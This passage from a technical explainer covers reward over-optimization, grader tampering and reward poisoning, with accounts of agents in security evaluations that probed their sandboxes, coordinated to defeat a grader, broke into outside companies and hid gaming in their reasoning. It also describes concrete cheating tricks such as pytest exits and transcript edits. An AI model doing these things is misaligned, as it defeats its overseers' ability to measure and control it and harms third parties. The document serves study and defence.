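proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

Distance is measured in visit counts, ‖R‖ is the steepness of the proxy's slope, and θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. In the example, the steepness is √2 = 1.41 and the true angle is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 1 on the second, so training stops at the turn. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 40 degrees would get a threshold of 0.91 and continue training past the turn.

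Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true return fell from its peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop optimisation as soon as the return under any reward function within the angle might decline, even if the true return would have kept rising. The researchers could calculate the angle because they knew the true reward, whereas a designer normally has to guess the angle.

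### Staying where the proxy was reliable

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a weaker and more realistic requirement. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the states and actions that a starting policy visits. For any new policy that stays within those states and actions, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

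Both gains are relative to the starting policy and in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the old ones:

χ² = Σ p²/b − 1

where b is the share of visits under the starting policy and p is the share under the new one.

In the three-policy example, suppose the starting defender follows A in 60 percent of episodes, B in 39 percent and C in 1 percent. If each episode is treated as a single choice, the proxy and the true score have a correlation of 0.86, so the proxy would seem good to someone who checked it against the defender's ordinary behavior. Always choosing B has a χ² of 1.6, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations. Always choosing C has a χ² of 99. The bound then allows a loss of almost 3 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.7.

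The bound suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the starting policy. The penalty weight λ rises from about half of σ at r = 0.86 to 87 percent of σ at r = 0.5.

Language-model training usually limits KL divergence instead, Σ p ln(p/b), which compares the probabilities of individual actions, not the states they lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this misses changes that build up over time. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but leaves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a defender that is slightly slower to restore machines could leave its network in a very different state.

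The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
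| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

For the chatbot, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting visited states. Every limit prevented the collapse, but the pandemic agent with the χ² limit achieved only about 11 percent of the improvement that the true reward made possible. The figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they had the true reward.

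### When a KL limit fails

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in the average score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how often the grader makes extreme errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), as it does for a power law.

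Suppose the chance that an answer's proxy score exceeds x is 1/x². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. If training raises their frequency to 1 percent, the average proxy score rises by at least about 10, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08. Raising the frequency of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least about 10, at a KL divergence of 0.00015. By favouring answers with rarer and larger proxy errors, training can raise the average proxy score by any amount while keeping the policy as close as required to the starting policy. The policy's true score hardly changes, because almost all of its answers are the same as before.

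With a light tail, the same gain requires a much larger KL divergence. If the chance of scoring above x were e^(−x), making 1 percent of scores exceed 1,000 would take a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true score, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true score without limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without any KL limit. Normally distributed errors cause only a weak Goodhart effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

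The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, most of the evidence suggested light tails. They also searched for text that one model would overrate. If 1 percent of answers had used their best example, the KL divergence would have been 13.35 and the average score would have risen by only 0.026. But a hand-written security grader could have a much heavier tail, for example if a bug sometimes awards a million points.

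Capping the reward removes the cause of the problem, but some true outcomes are themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention stock-market returns, and losses from security breaches are probably similar. A cap on the penalty for a breach would teach the defender to treat the theft of one password and the loss of every customer record as equally bad.

### The over-optimization curves of 2022

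Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how a true score rises and falls as a language model optimizes a learned proxy. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

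They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate.

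The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84, so d is about 1.35. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Sixteen samples would give a gain of 0.99, or 79 percent of the maximum. Designers who can't locate the peak therefore lose little by stopping well before it.

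Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method doesn't transfer to the other.

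"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) argues that adversarial Goodhart is probably absent from its results, because the models it tested weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. It warns that its curves might break down once models can do so. Current models are much more capable, so the 2022 constants are of historical interest, though later work has supported the general shape of the curves.

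### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the shape of the curve matters more than the exact formula.

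Kwa and colleagues' results made it unclear why the gold score fell. If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, it should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, so the answers that a proxy overrates most are also worse than average. Policy C is an extreme case of this.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

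√min(K, log M)

Raising the KL limit K helps until it reaches log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no more information for the agent to use, and further optimisation risks gaming the measure. The limit should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3 (ln 10).

They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0 percent, too close to tell which is right. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better when the labels had no noise. Over this 500-fold increase in data, √log M rises by only 40 percent. The formula doesn't give an absolute KL limit, because that also depends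 on how well comparisons from one task carry over to another. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers and left tests with policy training for later.

### Choosing a limit

If a ground-truth score is available, the simplest method is to evaluate saved versions of the agent during training and keep the best. This takes evaluation time, and luck will somewhat inflate the chosen version's score. Without a ground-truth score, Karwowski and colleagues' rule offers a guarantee if the assumed angle is wide enough, but it gives up a large share of the reward.

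A KL penalty is the standard alternative. The agent maximizes its proxy score minus a weight times the KL divergence, and the best policy then gives each option a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(proxy score / weight)

These are the results for the defender that starts with A, B and C at 60, 39 and 1 percent:

| Weight of the penalty | KL divergence | Proxy score | True score |
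|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 6.22 | 6.14 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 6.70 | 6.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 7.37 | 6.98 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 8.12 | 6.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 9.16 | 4.50 |
| 0 | 4.61 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

A weight between 1 and 2 works best here, but a designer can't tell that from the proxy column. Too large a weight loses some of the possible improvement, while too small a weight makes the defender worse than it was before training, so a designer who is unsure should choose the larger weight.

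A penalty may not be better than stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score, though they caution that this result could depend on the training settings. They also calculated that refitting the proxy to new comparisons k times during training would add βd ln k to the final gain, under simplifying assumptions that they didn't test. Refitting postpones the decline but requires new labels.

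Quantilization limits optimization by choosing at random among high-scoring options. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score and samples from the top fraction q of the starting policy's choices. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the starting policy does something disastrous in 0.1 percent of cases, a quantilizer with q = 10 percent does so in at most 1 percent.

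For the same defender, the top 40 percent consists of all the B and C episodes. The quantilizer then picks B 97.5 percent of the time and has a true score of 7.85, better than any KL penalty achieves. The true score is 7.40 at q = 10 percent and 6.43 at q = 80 percent, and at q = 1 percent the quantilizer always picks C. It does well here partly because it uses only the ranking of proxy scores. If a bug gave C a proxy score of 1,000, the quantilizer's choices wouldn't change, but a defender with a KL penalty of weight 2 would choose C almost every time.

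Choosing at random from the top fraction q of options sacrifices more when the best options are both rare and good. If proxy scores are accurate and normally distributed, the top 10 percent of options average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. But making q very small brings back the problem of over-optimising the proxy. Kwa and colleagues show that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true score, and the true score has a lighter tail, choosing at random among options above an ever higher threshold eventually gives no better true score than the starting policy.

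Quantilization also has to apply to whole episodes. If it is applied to each action separately and raises the chance of a disastrous one to 1 percent, a defender that acts 100 times has a 63 percent chance of taking at least one disastrous action. Sampling and ranking whole episodes avoids this, but it is practical mainly in a simulator.

### What fails in security

Gao and colleagues could query their gold model as often as they liked. A security team usually can't sample the true score, because it can't tell whether a month with no detected breaches was safe. Staged attacks by testers are the closest substitute, but they are slow. Suppose a breach occurs in 1 percent of exercises with one version of a defender and 2 percent with a later one. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 2,300 exercises per version, or 44 years for each at one exercise a week. A simulator can run that many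 in an afternoon, but its score is also a proxy.

Without true scores, a team must also guess the other quantities that the methods need. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty requires the correlation r, and Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an upper limit on the angle. A team can estimate r by investigating a random sample of ordinary incidents in depth, but the estimate will be of little use for rare attacks, which may not appear in the sample.

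The bounds also assume that the environment stays the same. Under that assumption, a defender kept close to its starting policy stays in situations where the proxy was reliable. On a real network, the attacker helps determine which situations the defender faces, so even a defender whose policy hasn't changed can reach states it never visited in training.

Finally, all these limits rely on the starting policy being acceptable. A defender trained on records of human operators who routinely ignored one kind of intrusion will start with the same habit. A KL penalty then makes the habit harder to unlearn, and a quantilizer can choose a better response only if the starting policy sometimes does.

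## Protecting the grader from the agent and from attackers

Limiting how hard an agent optimizes helps only if the score still comes from the designers' grader. An agent that can run commands may be able to reach the grader, and an agent trained for security work may have the skills to break into it.

### From gaming the measure to changing the grader

A reward is the result of a short chain:

reward = g(e(s))

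Here s is the state of the world, e(s) is the evidence that reaches the grader, and g is the rule that turns the evidence into a number. Gaming changes only the state of the world, as when the robot vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt and collects it again. Reward tampering changes the evidence, the rule or the recorded number. For example, deleting the grader's log changes the evidence, and editing the program that counts intrusions changes the rule.

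Tampering usually takes more work than gaming, but it can raise an agent's score when nothing else does. Suppose a task gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for a fail, with no penalty for getting caught. An agent that passes honestly 60 percent of the time would score lower on average with a tampering method that works 1 percent of the time. If the task is impossible to pass honestly, the same method is the agent's best option, because it raises the expected score from 0 to 0.01.

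Earlier language models rarely tampered with their reward. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide it in seven of those. By 2026, agents could work on one task for days and find previously unknown security flaws.

### What ExploitGym was meant to measure

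In July 2026, agents running two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It also let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their grader worked.

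ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each of which gives an agent a target program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to write an exploit, an attack that uses this vulnerability, and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted an accurate estimate of its models' skill before it chose safeguards for them, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Retrieving the flag was only a proxy for that skill, since an agent can also get a flag in other ways.

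Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because no attack could use the specified vulnerability to reach the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators put the share at 30 to 40 percent. OpenAI found only 198 tasks, or 22 percent, that no model had ever solved. The two figures conflict unless models had solved some "impossible" tasks by an unintended route. The trouble started with the unsolved tasks, which made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they set up.

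### A check that did not exist

Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. The sandboxes shared one internal service for installing software. Agents stuck on impossible tasks probed this service for a way to cheat, and on July 8 they found they could leave messages there for one another. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

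Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could compute the answer to any of their tasks. Submitting a computed flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's grader didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that a model would read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. Many also assumed that an agent was already disqualified if a computed flag appeared anywhere in its transcript.

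OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Here the agents' belief was wrong. The real grader had a flaw they could have exploited on the first night, but they spent the following days trying to defeat a stricter grader that OpenAI had never built.

Their work fell into three projects:

| Project | Purpose | Result by July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the target program with one that the intended vulnerability could break | Capture a flag in the approved way | Agents built replacements, but the investigators never saw the system load one |
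| Alter the transcript | Fake an approved capture or hide earlier cheating | Small tests worked, but the investigators saw no agent erase earlier entries |
| Interfere with the grading process | Obtain a pass directly | Agents learned the beginning of the command that runs the grader |

At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, contained output that an agent had altered. All the alterations the investigators found were obvious tests, though they may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the altered output in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors read some other record.

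The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day, agents gained control of some of the company's servers, and later downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of those active on the message board at the time. Early on July 12, most agents stopped running, apparently because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

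OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on July 19, about three weeks after an earlier warning. On June 27, responders had traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were already using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

### Stealing answers or studying the grader

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The early evidence fitted this explanation. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Hugging Face found that the only customer files the agents had accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, stored in five datasets. OpenAI's August report still describes agents that looked for solutions online.

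Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and reached a different conclusion. Agents that could already compute their flags, and were often confident that their tasks were impossible, had little use for a solution and hoped instead that records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 cited the grader's code, information about the grader, or access to it as a reason, but 89 also mentioned solutions or records of other runs. The grader was the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30 percent.

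The argument about the flags is more persuasive than these counts, because a language model did the classification and the investigators had no time to inspect it closely. The stolen files can't settle the question either, because a solution can serve both as an answer and as a clue to what the grader accepts. Many agents had no clear plan and joined hoping to find something useful to share.

The investigation was also narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and covered the period from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. They did not examine how training had produced the behavior or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on that model, and the researchers couldn't rule out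 that it had misled them. They had no access to the internal research model behind the other 95 percent.

METR took no payment for the work, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

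OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had also entered real systems during security tests. An outside company had built the exercises, in which a model had to find a flag in a fictional setting. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

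By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised that judgment. It now attributed the conduct to recklessness, meaning the models kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, meaning they discounted evidence that the systems were real.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence in isolation to separate copies of the model, they judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded at only 1 percent of its steps that the systems were real.

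Anthropic's researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

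Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted on the target in about 69 percent of replays. The rate fell to 23 percent when a notice on the system prohibited access, and to zero when an instruction from the operator prohibited it.

In these incidents, unlike OpenAI's, the Claude models worked alone and pursued the flag without attacking the grader, and Anthropic found no attempts at concealment. Anthropic wrote this assessment itself but has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

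### When the measure was the cause

All these models were trying to obtain a flag, so the measure set their goal. To judge whether the measure caused the harm, it is more useful to ask whether a better one would have prevented it.

By this test, the impossible tasks contributed more to the attack on Hugging Face than ExploitGym's measure did, because no honest attempt could pass, whether or not the measure checked where a flag came from. Before continuing the attack, one agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The measure accepted a flag from any source, but the agents assumed that OpenAI had already closed this loophole, so they turned to tampering. A stricter check can therefore shift an agent's effort from gaming the measure to defeating the check, if the agent can reach it.

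Faulty measures earlier in training probably did contribute to the incident. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent broke into the environment that held the original, copied the library and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that both this general kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure became more common over the training runs behind the incident.

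Training had also reinforced improvised communication between agents. This may help explain why some agents gave up their own tasks to gather information about the grader for the others, which an individual score wouldn't reward. However, many of these agents already regarded themselves as disqualified.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) isolates the effect of faulty measures better than the incidents do. The company trained a model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function, while the version before this training did not misbehave as much. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a Claude model trained this way carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Because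 every environment in the training had a loophole, the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few such environments would do in an ordinary training run.

In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions seem to have mattered more than the scoring. Opus 4.7 left the target alone after the operator prohibited access, even though the flag was still worth as much. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning.

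The fourth incident is the clearest case of a badly designed task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It recognized this and tried to abort, but a configuration error had disabled the abort command. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into another organization's system.

### Attackers who teach a defender the wrong lesson

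A grader also needs protection from outsiders. A defender that keeps learning on a live network gets its rewards from alerts, logs and analysts' labels, and an intruder may be able to influence all of these without touching the training software. In reward poisoning, an attacker corrupts the rewards so that a learning agent adopts a policy that suits the attacker. The attacker changes the evidence e(s), as in some forms of tampering, but here the agent is the victim.

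In the earlier login example, resetting the password works 80 percent of the time and isolating the machine 60 percent. Suppose the grader awards a point if no further alert arrives within an hour. An attacker who wants to discourage resets could trigger a harmless alert after half of the successful ones. Resets would then appear to work only 40 percent of the time, and a defender using the UCB exploration rule would settle on isolation.

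Over 100,000 suspicious logins, this defender would try a reset only about 500 times, so the attacker needs only about 200 false alerts. Because of them, the defender fails to remove an intruder about 20,000 more times than if it had always reset the password.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues studied agents that repeatedly choose among a few options using epsilon-greedy or UCB. They proved that an attacker who alters the rewards can make the agent choose the attacker's preferred option almost every time, without knowing the true average rewards. The total alteration grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, because the agent soon stops trying the options whose rewards the attacker has lowered. However, the attacker in their model sees every choice and can change each reward directly, which is more control than an intruder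 who can only trigger alerts has.

Security teams can make poisoning harder by basing rewards on evidence that an intruder can't easily produce, such as agreement between sensors that different administrators control. They can also limit how much one source or one day's data can change the policy, though this slows learning.

Random audits help because the attacker can't tell which outcomes an analyst will investigate. If an analyst checked a random 25 of the 500 resets above, about 10 of the audits would contradict the grader. The team could then restore a saved policy from before the attack and discard the suspect rewards. The safest option is to stop learning from live rewards and update the defender only in a simulator or on reviewed incidents, but the defender will then adapt more slowly to new attacks.

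### Keeping the grader out of reach

The grader should run on a system that the agent can't reach and receive only a copy of the finished work. In the July tests, part of the grading process interacted with the agent's environment, which let agents gather information about the grading. Separation also prevents simpler leaks, such as the one in Le and colleagues' patching benchmark, where the agent could read the grader's folder.

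Isolation also has to cover shared services. None of the July sandboxes had direct internet access, but all could reach the service for installing software. OpenAI has since removed that service from its research sandboxes and added a second, independent layer of network controls. Anthropic now asks outside testers to allow only one external connection by default, to the model, and to keep the access keys outside the sandbox. Testers also have to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

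Ozer and colleagues compared such controls in a simulation based on the July incident. A serious breach occurred in 2.5 percent of runs with weak controls, 1.9 percent with strong network isolation alone, 1.1 percent with strong monitoring alone, and 0.3 percent with strong controls of four kinds. The researchers chose all the inputs, and their model requires five separate failures before a breach occurs, so it is unsurprising that four strong controls did better than one. The percentages do not measure how often breaches happen in practice.

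Designers should remove impossible tasks or give the agent a way to report them. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. The surest way to confirm this is to demonstrate a solution, but a test that includes only solved problems can't measure skills beyond those of the best current solver. Some faulty tasks will therefore remain, so the agent needs a working command to stop and a way to reach a person. In the July incident, only three to six agents considered alerting anyone to what the others were doing, and none did. Some of them noted in their reasoning that they had no obvious way to do so.

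An agent could also earn credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If a correct report earned half a point, tampering with an impossible task would score better on average only if it worked more than half the time. Someone would have to confirm each report before awarding credit, or the agent would learn to call hard tasks impossible. With that check, an agent that reported every ExploitGym task would earn at most 11 percent of the points, even if all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible.

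The record of the agent's actions should come from a system that the agent can't write to. A separate network log also helps, because the agent would have to alter both records consistently to hide tampering. The agent's stated reasoning needs the same caution, since the agent writes it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. But in another incident, the same monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't described it in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases.

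Finally, designers should limit what can earn a score. The instructions should state which systems and methods are in scope. Anthropic recommends phrasing a limit as an order, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the agent has no access may turn out to be false. Even clear orders can become less effective during a long task. When researchers inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before one of Mythos 5's actions, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays, compared with 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

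A monitor can enforce the limits by ending any run that breaks them, and the grader can give that run no credit. In training, this can teach an agent to avoid the monitor, and Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to reduce that incentive. Enforcement also works only on violations the monitor catches. If it catches nine in ten, a tampering method that otherwise always works still has a 10 percent chance of success on an impossible task, where honest work cannot succeed. If full credit is one point, giving half a point for a confirmed report of the problem would make reporting worth five times as much as tampering, on average.

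## Testing a trained agent for gaming and correcting it

Some gaming will get past the limits and monitors that designers use during training, so the finished agent also needs testing. Testers can compare its reward with a score withheld from training, set it tasks that it can pass only by cheating, read its transcripts, and repeat the tests in environments that are new to it. If they find gaming, the developers have to change the training and test again.

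### Comparing the reward with a withheld score

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models on programming problems and ran their programs through two graders. The training reward came from pytest, a common Python testing tool that loads files the model has written and runs the model's code alongside the tests. A program could pass by ending the test run early with a success signal, by returning an object that tests as equal to anything, or by adding a settings file that makes pytest report failures as passes. A stricter grader, not used in training, called the program in isolation and compared its answers with the expected ones.

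For all four models, the pytest pass rate rose above the strict grader's pass rate during training. Such a gap is good evidence of gaming but doesn't prove it, since a strict grader can also reject a legitimate program over a formatting detail. Hu and colleagues therefore counted a program as a hack only if it passed pytest, failed the strict grader and contained one of the three tricks.

The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, because a program with the expected answers written into it passed both pytest and the strict grader, which used the same test inputs. Most of the two Qwen models' strict passes came from such programs. A withheld score should therefore use new inputs as well as a new grader.

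Withheld tests may add little to a careful reading of the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured gaming with withheld tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the withheld tests improved detection only slightly.

An agent's pass rate on security exercises can overstate its skill if it cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 offensive security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's infrastructure. Earlier audits of similar exercises had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs.

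### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

When an agent passes an ordinary task, someone has to check whether it cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids most of this work by changing one expected value in a programming problem's tests, so that every correct solution fails. An honest agent fails the altered test or reports that the test is wrong. An agent that passes has almost certainly cheated, for example by making its program return the wrong value for that one input. The leading models of 2025 frequently cheated, and stronger models generally did so more often.

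A pass shows that the agent is able and willing to break the rules when nothing else works. It doesn't show how often the agent cheats when honest work can succeed, which is probably less often. Each pass also needs a quick check, because an agent occasionally finds a general formula that happens to fit the faulty test.

A clean result is harder to interpret, because the agent may be honest, may have failed to find a cheat, or may have recognized a well-known test. Testers also can't learn whether the agent would use cheats that the environment doesn't allow. For example, if it can't reach the internet during the test, they won't find out whether it would look up the official patch.

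Testers can also do the opposite and leave the task solvable while planting a loophole that a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. The design measures gaming where honest success is possible, and it also tests whether warning an agent about some loopholes stops it from using others.

Kouremetis's results suggest that warnings reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Under the harshest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still obtained passes by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test infrastructure, which is arguably worse.

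### Reading the transcripts

Transcript review can find cheating that no tester planned for. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating in its cyber tests if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules forbid. An automated monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for this. The institute tested the monitor on known examples and treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, and also warns that it may have missed some.

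A confirmed case is the most informative positive result from any of these tests, because it shows what the agent did and often which flaw it exploited. An unconfirmed flag is only a reason to investigate further. A transcript with no flags is evidence against gaming only to the extent that the monitor can detect it.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how good such monitors are. It used 517 transcripts of coding work built for the test, of which 249 were honest and 268 contained gaming of 54 kinds. In one, an agent that was supposed to speed up some code raised the time limit instead. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts under instructions to keep the gaming subtle, and software engineers checked them.

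The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when judging one transcript at a time and 63 percent when comparing several. These figures are macro-F1 scores, which weight honest and gamed transcripts equally, not the share of hacks caught, as the paper sometimes describes them. On a set split this evenly, random guessing would score about 50 percent, so judging single transcripts was no better than guessing.

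Comparison helped most when the group contained many honest transcripts, which show the monitor what normal work looks like. The models had more trouble with gaming that depends on the purpose of the task than with gaming visible in the code itself, while people handled both well. All the models are about a year old, so the scores probably understate what current monitors can do. The scores don't contradict the good results in *EvilGenie*, because Gabor and colleagues describe unambiguous cases and Deshpande and colleagues deliberately left out easy ones.

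Reviewers shouldn't rely on the agent's own account, either in its written reasoning or in its answers to later questions. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, nothing in the training rewarded concealment, yet the written reasoning omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30 percent of cases for the Qwen models and nearly all cases for the other two. All five models in the British tests cheated, and according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time when questioned.

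### Repeating the tests in new environments

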